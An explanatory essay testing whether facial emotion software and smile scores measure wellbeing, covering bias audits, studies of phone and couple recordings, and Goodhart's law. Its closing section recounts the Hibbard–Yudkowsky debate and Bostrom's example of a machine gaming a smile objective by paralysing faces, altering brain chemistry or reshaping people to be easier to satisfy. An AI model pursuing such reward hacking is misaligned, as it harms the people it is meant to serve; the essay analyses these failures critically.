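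Software that reads faces well can still be miscalibrated for users who are happy less often than the people it was calibrated on, just as a smile is weaker evidence of happiness during a bad patch. If a developer calibrated a product on pictures of people who were happy half the time, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the person is happy. Among users who are happy only 20% of the time, the prior odds are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means a 50% chance. The developer can correct the scores by collecting self-reports from the new users, but this won't make the software better at telling happy moments from unhappy ones.

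The second step is hard because collections of "natural" faces contain many posed ones. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged that 46.5% of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% of a sample from RAF-DB were posed. They looked for recognizable actors, plain studio backgrounds, and people staring at the camera in bright artificial light. They also counted a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised. Raised cheeks mostly show how strong a smile is, so this rule probably misclassified some weak natural smiles as posed and some strong posed smiles as natural. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the other clues are reasonable. A model trained on actors and stock photographs may do worse on someone reading messages in bed.

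### Eight commercial products against human raters

Dupré and colleagues gave 937 short videos to eight commercial products and 14 people. About half of the videos showed people posing one of the six basic emotions on instruction, and the others showed students reacting spontaneously to scenes from films and television. The human raters chose the expected emotion 72% of the time. The products averaged 54%, ranging from 48% for CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo to 62% for Emotient's Facet.

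The two best products came close to the human raters on posed faces, but most products did worse on spontaneous ones. The human raters' confidence, measured by how many of them chose the same word, also predicted their accuracy better than the products' confidence scores predicted theirs.

These results describe products as they were in 2020, and some have since changed or left the market. A more lasting problem is how the study defined a correct answer. For the posed videos, it was the emotion the person had been told to show, and for the spontaneous ones, it was the judgement of the researchers who built the collection. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a product could detect feelings. The study does show that the products were worse than ordinary people at the easier task of reading faces the way other people read them.

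### Errors that depend on race and age

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on official photographs of professional basketball players. The players were of similar age and fitness, dressed alike and faced the camera. Rhue reports in *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, an article in The Conversation, that Face++ rated the Black players as twice as angry as the white players on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous.

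In two of the 400 photographs, the difference arose in the emotion scores. Face++ gave Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, so a product that used only that score would have treated the two men alike. But Face++ rated Hayward, who is white, as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison, who is Black, as 39.2% happy and 27% angry.

Two photographs can't establish a pattern, and players with equal smiles might differ in the brows or eyes, so Rhue compared players across the whole set who smiled to the same degree. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. With Microsoft's service, the gap appeared when the expression was ambiguous and vanished as the smile widened. That gap would have affected a user with a slight smile more than one with a grin, and slight smiles are probably more common in front of a phone.

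Khan and Stinson found a related pattern with more groups and two newer models. They ran the models on a large collection of faces and examined samples of those labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Of the faces with these negative labels, 23.4% of those that observers saw as white were smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces, 35.6% of East Asian faces and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. For Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the difference from white faces could have been due to chance.

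These are percentages of the negative labels, so they don't give the chance that a smiling person receives one. That chance also depends on how many people in each group were smiling and how many negative labels each group received. Still, roughly a quarter to a third of the sampled negative labels were on smiling faces. Only 4% of the training images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin, which may explain part of the difference between groups. The labels may explain another part, because people tend to judge faces more negatively when they see the person as belonging to another race, and adding more faces with biased labels would not correct this.

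Age can matter at least as much. *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues) tested services from Amazon, Face++, Microsoft and Sighthound in 2019 and again in 2020, using posed photographs of 171 adults in three age groups. All four services were most accurate for people aged 19 to 31 and least accurate for those aged 69 to 80, and none averaged more than 68% for the oldest group. Human judges had recognized the expressions at least 95% of the time, so the older faces were readable. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) found that age produced the strongest bias in two research models, which performed best for people under 34. The direction of the ethnic bias depended on the model, so a buyer can't assume that one product's audit applies to another.

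### A robot that saw disgust

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) compared software's emotion labels with people's self-reports. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two live conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. A language model wrote the robot's lines to evoke a chosen emotion. A camera module classified each person's emotion from their face, and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified it from what they said. After each conversation, participants reported what they had felt.

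| | What participants reported | What the face module detected |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answers in 40 conversations | Happiness (14), calm (9), attention (8) | Disgust (14), anger (11) |

Dragut and colleagues left calm and attention out when they calculated the module's accuracy, because it had no categories for them. The module was right in 5 of the remaining 21 conversations, or 23.8%, against 16.7% for random guessing. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 45%, so the study can't show that the module did better than chance. Leaving out calm and attention also made the module look more accurate than it would be in practice, where it would have to label calm and attentive people too. It labelled five of the eight attentive people as disgusted.

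Dragut and colleagues attribute the errors to a "poker face". People concentrate when they talk to a machine, and a still face with lowered brows resembles anger or disgust. *The Thrill of Speedy Descents* (Hetland, Kjelstrup and colleagues, 2019), a study of mountain bikers, gives this explanation some support. It notes that interest and sadness both involve raising the inner brows while drawing them down, and differ mainly in the mouth. FaceReader had matched 88% of the intended emotions in two standard sets of posed expressions. But when Hetland's team filmed 24 riders during a descent, the software's scores had no significant association with the emotions the riders reported afterwards. With so few riders, the study could have missed a moderate association, and the feelings riders remembered may differ from those they had during the descent.

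GPT-4 did better, matching the self-reports in 45% of the robot conversations while choosing from more emotions, but always answering "happiness" would have matched them in 14 of 40, or 35%. The researchers also chose the topics, and just before reporting their own emotion, participants had to say which emotion the robot was trying to evoke, so both the reports and GPT-4's answers may partly reflect what the conversation was about. Unlike the camera, GPT-4 tended to conclude that people felt bad now when they told a story about having once been scared.

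### Passengers who felt unsafe

In the robot study, the software might have misread the faces, or the faces might not have shown the participants' feelings. The driving study helps separate these explanations. Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator of an automated car, which at one point braked hard for a pedestrian. Participants continuously rated their comfort from 0 to 10 by turning a knob, and their ratings fell sharply during the event.

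The researchers could analyse 24 of the faces. They excluded the others because the comfort ratings were inconsistent or because glasses, a lowered head or skin tone prevented the software from reading the face reliably. Fifteen of the 24 stayed neutral throughout. Of the nine that changed, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never the main expression. The discomfort didn't show on most faces. When the researchers compared the output with the recordings, they found that the software had described the visible expressions accurately and hadn't missed any obvious reaction.

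The participants knew they were in a simulator and many enjoyed it, so the "happy" labels may have been partly correct, since people can enjoy being frightened. But the participants also reported feeling uncomfortable, and a wellbeing product that logged only their smiles would have recorded the drive as slightly happy.

Other signals did better. A model that used only skin conductance predicted comfort in the right direction for all 14 people in a further test, and significantly for 11 of them. A model that used only the car's movements did much better than that, and adding skin conductance to it made little difference. These results probably overstate the car-movement model's accuracy, because everyone experienced the same few recorded drives, so the model was tested on the same braking it was trained on.

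Choi and colleagues' software tracked moderately well how much joy people felt while watching comedy clips. But because some faces are more informative than others, an audit on comedy clips would be a poor guide to how the same software performs in a car or a conversation.

### Language models that can see

Multimodal language models take in images, sound and text and answer in words. They don't need a fixed list of emotions, so a model could describe a frowning user as concentrating. They can also take into account what the person is doing. In principle, these abilities remove two serious weaknesses of older classifiers.

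The published tests that are easiest to run still use observers' answers as the standard. For *EmoMM* (2026), annotators separately rated the words, sound and picture of video clips as negative, neutral or positive. To rate the picture, they muted the sound and considered only the face, gestures and visible actions. Researchers can use these ratings to test what a model does when someone's words are cheerful and their face isn't. But the ratings can't show whether the words or the face better matched how the person felt.

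*EmotionHallucer* (2025) found that models were most accurate on written questions about emotions, less accurate on images, and least accurate on audio and video. The researchers suggest that a shortage of good emotional labels is one reason. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about current ones. A high score on a newer test of the same kind would show that a model labels faces as annotators do. A developer who wanted to show that the model correctly identifies how users feel would have to repeat something like the robot study with the newer model, giving it the video as well as the words.

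### What better models and more signals can fix

Supporters of face scores can reasonably reply that these audits tested weak software on isolated faces, whereas people don't judge each other's feelings from the face alone. Better models, knowledge of the situation, and signals such as voice and heart rate should all help, though how much depends on the kind of error.

| Source of error | What would reduce it |
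|---|---|
| The software fails to find or track the face | Better models and more varied training images |
| The software reads some groups less accurately | More images of those groups, with labels checked for bias |
| No available word fits the person's state | More labels, or a description of the movement instead of an emotion |
| Observers misjudge what people feel | Training on self-reports instead of observer labels |
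| Different feelings produce the same face | Information from outside the face |
| A feeling produces no visible movement | Information from outside the face |

Developers can already train models on people's self-reports. Wu and colleagues' toolkit, for instance, includes a function that predicts scores on a self-report depression questionnaire. A model trained this way can do better than the observers whose labels would otherwise limit it, but it can't recover information that the camera didn't record. If 100 moments look identical on video, and people were content in 60 and sad in 40, the best possible guess from the face is "content" every time, which is wrong in 40.

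Context can improve on this. Suppose the person had recently spoken to a friend in 50 of those moments, and was content in 45 of them. In the other 50, the person was content in only 15. Software with access to this information could label the first group "content" and the second "sad", and it would be right 80 times instead of 60. An extra signal can't lower the best achievable accuracy and may raise it a lot.

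People who know the context of a face may see what they expect to see. In Cabitza and colleagues' experiment, about half of the students watched the source video before rating frames from it. The video showed a teacher gently waking a sleeping student while the others giggled. Students who had watched it saw more enjoyment in the same faces. They may have been right, since the scene was funny, but they agreed with each other about enjoyment no more than students who hadn't watched it (0.42 against 0.44). They agreed somewhat more about sadness, anger and fear. A model trained on raters' labels can learn their expectations about a situation as easily as their reading of a face.

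Other signals are also ambiguous. Skin conductance rises when people feel unsafe, but also when they are carsick or working hard, so it indicates activation much better than pleasantness. A wellbeing score needs to measure pleasantness to distinguish an exciting evening from a frightening one.

Context also affects who bears the errors. In the example with the friend, the software is wrong about the 15 moments when someone was content without having spoken to anyone. If these moments are spread across different people, the harm to each is small. But if most belong to one person who likes being alone, the app will label that person sad day after day. Overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so the auditor has to compare scores with self-reports separately for each person.

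## Checking whether smiling tracks wellbeing over days and years

A product's score could pass such an audit, matching how pleasant each user feels whenever the camera records them, and still be a poor measure of wellbeing. A student nurse may spend a year on exhausting shifts and consider it the most worthwhile year of her life. Someone else may laugh at videos every evening and still want to leave their job and town. The nurse would probably report higher life satisfaction but get a lower score from the camera.

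A developer could reply that a person's expression at a single moment isn't meant to show how their life is going, and that an average over thousands of moments will do better. Whether the average is better depends on which errors it removes.

### What averaging leaves in

If the random error in a single reading has a standard deviation of s, the random error in the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of s/√n, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the random error to a tenth. Averaging does not remove bias. If people measure their height with shoes on, their average height will be too high however many measurements they take.

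A camera that records only at certain times can give a biased estimate of a person's average wellbeing. Suppose a man spends two of his 16 waking hours on his phone. He would rate those two hours 6 out of 10 for pleasantness and the other 14 hours 4, so his day averages (2 × 6 + 14 × 4) / 16, or 4.25. A perfect detector that works only while he uses the phone will report 6, however many clips it records.

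A constant error of this kind would matter little for tracking changes. But suppose a more entertaining app raises his average during phone hours to 7, while poor sleep lowers it to 3.5 for the rest of the day. His true average falls to 3.94, but his score rises by a full point.

### What Google's phones recorded

Poh and colleagues averaged data from 405,448 clips of 233 American adults, recorded over one week. Google had collected the clips to test whether a phone camera could measure heart rate, so the participants didn't know that anyone would study their smiles. This is a strength because people who know that researchers are looking for happiness may act happier than they are.

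The network was also good at spotting visible smiles. It agreed with human raters on 90.8% of test photographs, 41% of which showed smiles, and was about equally accurate for men and women and for light, medium and dark skin.

The selection of clips is more worrying. Participants reviewed their clips before uploading them and were told to delete any that showed other people or anything sensitive. The median participant approved 84%. People smile more in company, so the deleted clips may well have included a disproportionate number of smiles. They may also have included some moments of distress. Poh and colleagues point out that a finished product wouldn't need this review. It would therefore record a different mix of moments from the one they studied.

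Taking the logarithm of the smile probability also means that a day's average can rise without any extra smiles, because ratios count instead of differences. If the probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% in 50 clips of a straight face, the day's total rises by 50 × ln 2, or about 35. Five clips that change from a straight face at 0.1% to an obvious smile at 90% add about the same amount, 5 × ln 900, or about 34.

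Poh and colleagues then subtracted each person's own average so that habitual smilers wouldn't dominate the results. Smile intensity was lowest on Monday, rose through the week apart from a slight dip on Thursday, and peaked on Sunday. Across the days of the week, it correlated at .92 with happiness in a national poll. On weekdays, it dipped at about 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. and rose in the evening. This daily pattern correlated at .80 with earlier results from the day reconstruction method, in which people rate the episodes of the previous day.

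### How much a correlation of .92 can show

The .92 comes from seven pairs of numbers, one for each day of the week. The happiness figures came from the Gallup/Healthways poll. According to Roach (2015), the poll had interviewed about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day since 2008. These were different people from Google's participants. The paper reports no comparison between anyone's smiles and that person's rating of how happy they felt.

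A high correlation across the seven days of the week is easy to get when most of the variation is between weekdays and weekends. Suppose happiness is level from Monday to Thursday, 1 point higher on Friday and 3 points higher on Saturday and Sunday. A variable that is 1 on Saturday and Sunday and 0 on other days would have a correlation of .97 with it. Counts of weekend habits, such as switching off the alarm clock or eating pancakes, might correlate with happiness nearly as well.

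The poll also asked people whether they had smiled or laughed, and the camera's weekly pattern had a correlation of .93 with their answers. Happiness and smiling both rise at weekends, so the comparison can't show whether the phones were tracking happiness or only smiling.

The weekly pattern is probably real. *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being*, a review of studies that repeatedly ask people how they feel, also reports that people are happier on Saturdays than on Mondays. But Helliwell and Wang (2014), whose *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being* is the source of Google's happiness figures, found that only part of wellbeing follows this pattern. At weekends, people reported more happiness, enjoyment and laughter, and less anxiety, sadness and anger. Their ratings of their lives, on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, did not vary by day of the week.

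A question about life as a whole should produce this result, since a person's life doesn't get worse every Monday. A score with a strong weekly rhythm is therefore behaving like a measure of affect. If a company presented the .92 as evidence that smiling tracks life satisfaction, the poll behind the figure would contradict that claim.

### When the group matches and its members don't

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a correlation between group averages. The table gives an invented example with two people. Ana is a receptionist who smiles at visitors all week and spends her Sundays happily reading alone. Ben likes his quiet job and dreads the family lunches where he smiles politely. Happiness is out of 10, and smiles are per hour.

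| | Monday | Wednesday | Sunday | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's happiness | 2 | 5 | 8 | |
| Ana's smiles | 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Ben's happiness | 6 | 5 | 4 | |
| Ben's smiles | 2 | 5 | 8 | −1 |
| Average happiness | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Average smiles | 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The averages match perfectly, but an app that read either person's smiles as happiness would be wrong every time their mood changed.

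Real people are unlikely to be this perverse, but the same gap can arise without anyone's smiles running opposite to their mood. Suppose that a share c of the variation in both smiling and happiness comes from a weekly rhythm that everyone has in common, and that the rest of each person's smiling has nothing to do with how happy they are. The correlation for one person is then c. For averages over N people it is

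correlation of averages = c / (c + (1 − c) / N)

If the weekly rhythm accounts for 5% of the variation, the correlation for one person is .05, which is close to useless. For averages over 233 people, it is .05 / (.05 + .95/233), or .92. Google's comparison of group averages therefore can't show whether smile scores contain a lot of information about any individual or almost none.

The weekly pattern is small compared with the differences between people. In the paper's model of daily scores, smile intensity was 0.071 higher on weekends, while the standard deviation between people's usual levels was √0.763, or 0.87, about twelve times as large. The methods section refers to "baseline differences in well-being" between participants, but the study never tested whether people with higher usual levels were happier. They might just have had more expressive faces. Women scored 0.274 higher than men,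 which fits the earlier finding that women smile more.

The links with healthy behaviour were weak. On days when people took one standard deviation more steps (about 4,900), their score was 0.043 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.085. The size of this link varied between people, and if it followed a bell curve with the variance in the paper (0.012), about a third of them would have smiled less on days when they walked more. An app that told everyone to walk because walking goes with smiling would be relying on a pattern that was reversed for many of them.

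Scores were also slightly higher on brighter days. Light may improve people's mood, but it also makes them squint. Squinting raises the cheeks, which could increase the probability that a network assigns to a smile, and the logarithm makes small increases matter. The researchers excluded underexposed frames, but this wouldn't correct for squinting.

Screen time was not significantly linked to smiling, and Poh and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier evidence that phone use has a negligible effect on wellbeing. Their result adds little to that evidence, because the camera couldn't detect whether screen time harmed the rest of the day, for example through a missed conversation or a bad night's sleep.

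The study moderately supports using smile scores to describe how a population's mood changes over a day or a week. It doesn't support using them to rank people or compare groups, because the researchers subtracted each person's average before comparing the scores with the poll and the earlier diary data. Tracking one person's mood would require that person's own reports.

### Comparing people's faces with their own moods

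In *MoodCam*, Islam, Zhang and Bae (2024) installed an app on the phones of 25 people for four weeks. The app took a ten-second burst of photographs when someone unlocked the phone or opened certain apps, and it recorded 15,995 of these sessions. Three times a day, the participants rated how pleasant and how activated they felt, each from −4 to 4.

The researchers counted ratings below zero as low and the rest as high. They trained a model on 24 people's facial movements, head positions and eye openings, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for each participant. The results are given as AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high moment than to a randomly chosen low one. Guessing gives an AUC of .50, and a perfect model gives 1.

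| Mood the model had to predict | AUC for pleasantness | AUC for activation |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment | .64 | .63 |
| Average for the day | .64 | .58 |
| Average for the next day | .60 to .61 | .60 to .63 |

Given one pleasant and one unpleasant moment, the model would pick the pleasant one 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but an app that offered comfort whenever it detected a bad mood would often interrupt people who felt fine and miss people who felt bad. Averaging over a whole day did not help, which suggests that random error wasn't the main problem.

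The model predicted the next day's mood almost as well as the current day's. This may be partly because moods can last, but the model may also have been picking up which people tended to be in a good mood, which would not help an app notice when a particular user's mood had changed. *Low-Burden Digital Phenotyping of Affective Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem with measures of emotion in general, which are often only modestly reliable for changes within a person, even when they reliably distinguish one person from another.

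Islam and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of high moods a model detects with the share of its high-mood predictions that are correct. The best was .85, for the next day's pleasantness. F1 depends on how common high moods are, so this score can't be compared directly with an AUC of .61. If 74% of days were pleasant, a program that always predicted "pleasant" would get an F1 of (2 × .74) / (1 + .74), which is also .85.

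The study had 25 participants with an average age of 28, so it can't give a precise estimate for the general public. It also used much more than smiles, and the results can't show what smiles contributed. The text describes both removing one type of feature at a time and evaluating each type independently, so it's unclear which method produced the results. Islam and colleagues plan to build models that adapt to each user, which might do better.

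### Smiles and depression over 16 weeks

In *Designing an Affective Mobile Probe to Measure Smile Dynamics in Depression*, a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed people short videos meant to make them smile and recorded their faces (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The participants also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 24. The analysis covers 684 people and 2,702 observations over 16 weeks.

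People who showed more intense Duchenne smiles at videos they liked tended to have lower depression scores. A person's depression score also tended to be lower than usual when they smiled more than usual at such a video.

This is better evidence for tracking one person than anything in the Google study, because it compares people with themselves on a measure that matters to them. The method also removes much of the ambiguity about why someone is smiling. In all-day phone recordings, a dull afternoon can look the same as a loss of pleasure, but a person who likes a funny video and barely smiles at it may be showing a symptom of depression. The method still relies on self-reports of whether people liked the video.

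*Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings* (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same clinical trial, gives a sense of how much the face adds. People with depressive symptoms spent 90 seconds describing an emotional experience from the past day, up to six times each, and models then estimated their PHQ-8 scores. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each method explained and the average size of its errors.

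| What the estimate used | Variation explained | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average score | 0% | 3.79 |
| Voice, words and face, with no earlier scores for the person | 7% | 3.63 |
| The person's own average on earlier surveys | 49.2% | 2.47 |
| Face, plus a personal baseline | 52.5% | 2.45 |
| Voice, words and face, plus a personal baseline | 53.8% | 2.43 |

A person's earlier answers explained about half the variation. Adding facial expression data reduced the average error by 0.02 points on a 24-point scale. Even this may overstate the face's contribution, because the models with a personal baseline also pull unusual averages towards the middle of the group, which tends to improve predictions by itself.

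The second row matters most for ranking strangers. Explaining 7% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about .26. If scores follow a bell curve, a guess based on face, voice and words together about whether someone is more depressed than the typical participant would be right about 58% of the time.

The two papers don't conflict, because a link within individuals can be real and still be too small to replace a questionnaire that takes a couple of minutes. A clinic could reasonably study smile tests as a supplement between questionnaires, but these results wouldn't justify changing a patient's treatment because of one weak smile. Depression scores also measure only part of wellbeing, since a person can have no symptoms and still find their life empty.

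### Couples' faces and the happiness of their marriages

In December 2026, news sites reported that software could identify unhappy marriages from couples' faces, in stories including StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026) and Prada's *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages* (2026). They describe an experiment by Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection*, which measured how much partners' faces moved in sync, not how much either partner smiled overall.

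The researchers had recordings of about 150 couples, made between 2015 and 2017 for another purpose. Each couple had held two ten-minute conversations. Only 27 couples had at least a minute of footage in which the software could track both faces at once, and the researchers analyzed the first such minute.

Software measured 20 facial movements in each partner, 25 times a second. For each movement, the researchers multiplied the two partners' intensities at every instant and added up the results over a window of 8 to 40 seconds:

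synchrony = Σ (husband's intensity × wife's intensity)

This formula doesn't isolate synchrony, because broader smiles also raise the score. If both partners hold a smile at intensity 5 for three readings, the score is 25 + 25 + 25, or 75. If both smiles grow from 1 to 2 to 3 in perfect step, it is 1 + 4 + 9, or 14. Subtracting each partner's average first would have avoided this.

A program then sorted the couples into two clusters without any data on how happy they were. The news stories emphasize that the clusters had a silhouette score of 0.8, compared with 0.46 for a method based on simple statistics such as averages. A silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, but it does not measure whether the happy couples are in one cluster and the unhappy couples in the other.

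The results were much weaker on that question. Fourteen couples had lower marriage scores and 13 had higher ones. StudyFinds reports that the method grouped most of the lower-scoring couples together, but fewer than half of the higher-scoring ones. It therefore sorted at most 20 of the 27 couples correctly (all 14 lower-scoring couples and 6 higher-scoring ones), while labeling every couple unhappy would have been right for 14.

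The dividing line also makes the method look better than it is. Fora and colleagues set it at a combined score of 80 out of 90, partly by looking at how the marriage scores fell across the clusters, and they describe it as specific to this sample. Two partners who each gave their marriage 39 out of 45 would count as "Distressed/At-Risk", although the paper cites a clinical threshold of 29 or below for one person.

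Prada writes that the researchers found the happiest couples knew when to share a feeling and when to give each other space. In the paper, this is a theory about healthy relationships that might explain the clusters, and the researchers didn't test it.

*The Dance of Smiles* (2025) is more convincing because it compared couples seeking therapy with couples who weren't distressed. The undistressed couples' smiles were more synchronized. Together, the two studies make it plausible that groups of happy and unhappy couples differ in how their faces move together, but they don't support ranking couples or diagnosing a particular couple. Neither study helps a product that watches one person's face, because measuring synchrony requires both partners' faces.

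### Old photographs and later lives

The boldest claims about smiling are that it predicts wellbeing years later. In 2001, LeeAnne Harker and Dacher Keltner reported that women who smiled more intensely in their college yearbook photographs tended to have higher wellbeing and better marriages up to 30 years later. In 2012, Patrick Seder and Shigehiro Oishi reported that students who smiled more in their first-semester Facebook profile photographs were more satisfied with their lives three and a half years later, even after the researchers accounted for how satisfied the students had been at the start.

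A smile in a single photograph may predict wellbeing years later because it reflects a stable trait, such as cheerfulness. But people know they are posing for a yearbook, and they choose their own profile pictures, so the smile may also show that they are sociable or want to seem friendly. Sociable people may later be happier because they have more friends. If so, the photograph is a rough indicator of sociability, and getting a person to smile more would not improve their later wellbeing.

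In the best-known study of this kind, from 2010, Ernest Abel and Michael Kruger rated the smiles of professional baseball players in photographs from 1952 and compared the ratings with how long the players lived. According to The Psychologist, among the players who had died, the 63 who weren't smiling had lived to an average age of 72.9, the 64 with partial smiles to 75, and the 23 with Duchenne smiles to 79.9. The players' attractiveness was not linked to how long they lived.

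Dufner, Brümmer and colleagues (2018), in *Does smile intensity in photographs really predict longevity?*, tried to repeat the result with an almost identical sample of 224 players, another 527 from the same cohort, and then all of the more than 13,000 players in the database. The apparent link between smiling and a longer life disappeared once they accounted for when the players were born. According to The Psychologist, players from earlier generations rarely smiled in photographs and also had shorter lives.

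Pooling data from different generations can create a false link between smiling and lifespan. Suppose that in an older generation of 100 players, 20 smile and everyone lives to 72, while in a younger generation of 100, 60 smile and everyone lives to 78. Smiling makes no difference within either generation. But when the two are pooled, the 80 smilers live to an average of (20 × 72 + 60 × 78) / 80 = 76.5, and the 120 others to (80 × 72 + 40 × 78) / 120 = 74, so smiling appears to add 2.5 years.

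Dufner's team thought the original finding was probably a false positive, but they couldn't be certain why their results differed because they didn't know exactly which photographs Abel and Kruger had used. FORRT's *Smile Intensity in Photographs Predicts Longevity*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists their attempt to replicate it as a failure.

Birth year can't easily explain the yearbook or Facebook results, because the people in each study were students of about the same age. The results offer some support for the claim that groups of people who smile more in photographs are later somewhat more satisfied. They are a poor basis for ranking individuals, since many contented people look serious in photographs. They also can't support tracking a person over time, because each study compared a single early photograph with later wellbeing, not changes in a person's smile with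 changes in their life.

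## Testing what happens when a system optimizes the score

None of these studies used a smile score to choose what people saw next. A system that optimizes users' emotions does, and this can break a link between smiling and happiness that held when researchers only observed people.

### How a useful measure becomes a bad target

Suppose a smile score correlates .30 with felt happiness, and felt happiness correlates .50 with wellbeing. The first figure is the average correlation Durán and Fernández-Dols found between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expression. If the score is related to wellbeing only through felt happiness, the score and wellbeing correlate .30 × .50, or .15. A company that picks videos two standard deviations above average on the score can expect a gain in wellbeing of 2 × .15, or 0.30 standard deviations. That gain would be worthwhile, but the prediction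 assumes that high scores in the feed have the same causes as high scores in the original data.

To see how the causes can change, split the score into two parts:

score = happiness + everything else that moves the face

Factors other than happiness also affect the score, including company, politeness, squinting and a startled laugh. If these are independent of happiness, a correlation of .30 between happiness and the score means that happiness accounts for .30², or 9%, of the variation in the score.

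Suppose a product team has 12 weeks to raise the score. Finding videos that make viewers happier takes four weeks per point, while adding clips of laughing people, which make viewers smile back, takes one. The team can gain 3 points through happiness or 12 through laughing faces. If its only goal is the score, it will spend all its time on laughing faces and nobody will be any happier. In practice, each further point usually takes longer as the easy options run out, which would lead the team to mix the two methods. But if the time per point rises in proportion to the points already gained by that method, and happiness still takes four times as long at the same number of points, only a fifth of the gain will come from happiness.

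That calculation did not use the correlation of .30. A correlation reflects how much happiness and the other influences on a score vary when nothing is optimizing it, while an optimizer's results depend on which of them is easier to change. A score with a correlation of .90 could therefore fail as a target if the other influences were very easy to change, and a score with a correlation of .30 could be fairly safe if the system could change a person's expression only by making them happier.

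Searching a large enough collection can cause the same failure without anyone intending it. Suppose that 5 videos out of 1,000 contain a feature that adds ten standard deviations to the smile score, regardless of what viewers feel. In a validation study, those five videos would lower the correlation only from .30 to about .25. But a feed that showed the top five videos would show exactly those five, and their viewers would on average be no happier than viewers of the other videos. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

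### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

The best-known argument about optimizing smiles began with a proposal for controlling machines far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for such machines because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted the machines to love people instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into the basic values of more powerful machines, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them.

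Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed more than counting smiles. He wanted the machines to predict future happiness as well, and suggested adding health and wealth. He also warned against using a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a machine could satisfy this goal by giving people a euphoric drug or replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied in an email headed "Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis" that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness goes with things like family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with misery. He wrote that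 he valued the happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the design to a neural network that had supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of spotting tanks. In an email headed "Re: Two draft papers", Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using a network like the one in the tank story. He argued that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, so a tiny drawing wouldn't fool it. He also said he had already changed the design in 2004, so that machines would keep relearning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that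 the objection contradicted itself, because it depended on a machine being clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart doesn't determine how to classify them. The machine would certainly distinguish a molecular smiley from a face. But training examples of smiles, frowns, cats and boats would fit a rule that counts the molecule as a smile just as well as a rule that doesn't. People reject the molecule because they know what they wanted the machine to do, and the pictures don't contain that information.

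Yudkowsky's other argument is stronger because it applies even if Hibbard's smile detector is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile. He thought Hibbard's 2004 version would fail similarly, because the machine would mass-produce things that expressed agreement.

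Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but he later found a different fault in his own idea. By 2008, he wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, replaced the idea with a new proposal, and called the smiley-face argument moot.

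Hibbard was right that a good recognizer can tell a drawing from a face, but better recognition doesn't protect against real smiles that come from something other than happiness. The error he admitted is more worrying for anyone seeking a better target than smiles, because it also affects reported life satisfaction, which a system could raise by getting people to expect less from life.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an example in which the machine does not misrecognize smiles. As the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes it, programmers tell a machine to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into a permanent smile. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, adds that the machine might instead alter people's brain chemistry. It also notes that failures on this scale would require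 a machine more competent than any before it.

A video feed can't paralyse anyone, but each of these failures has a milder form that needs no unusual intelligence.

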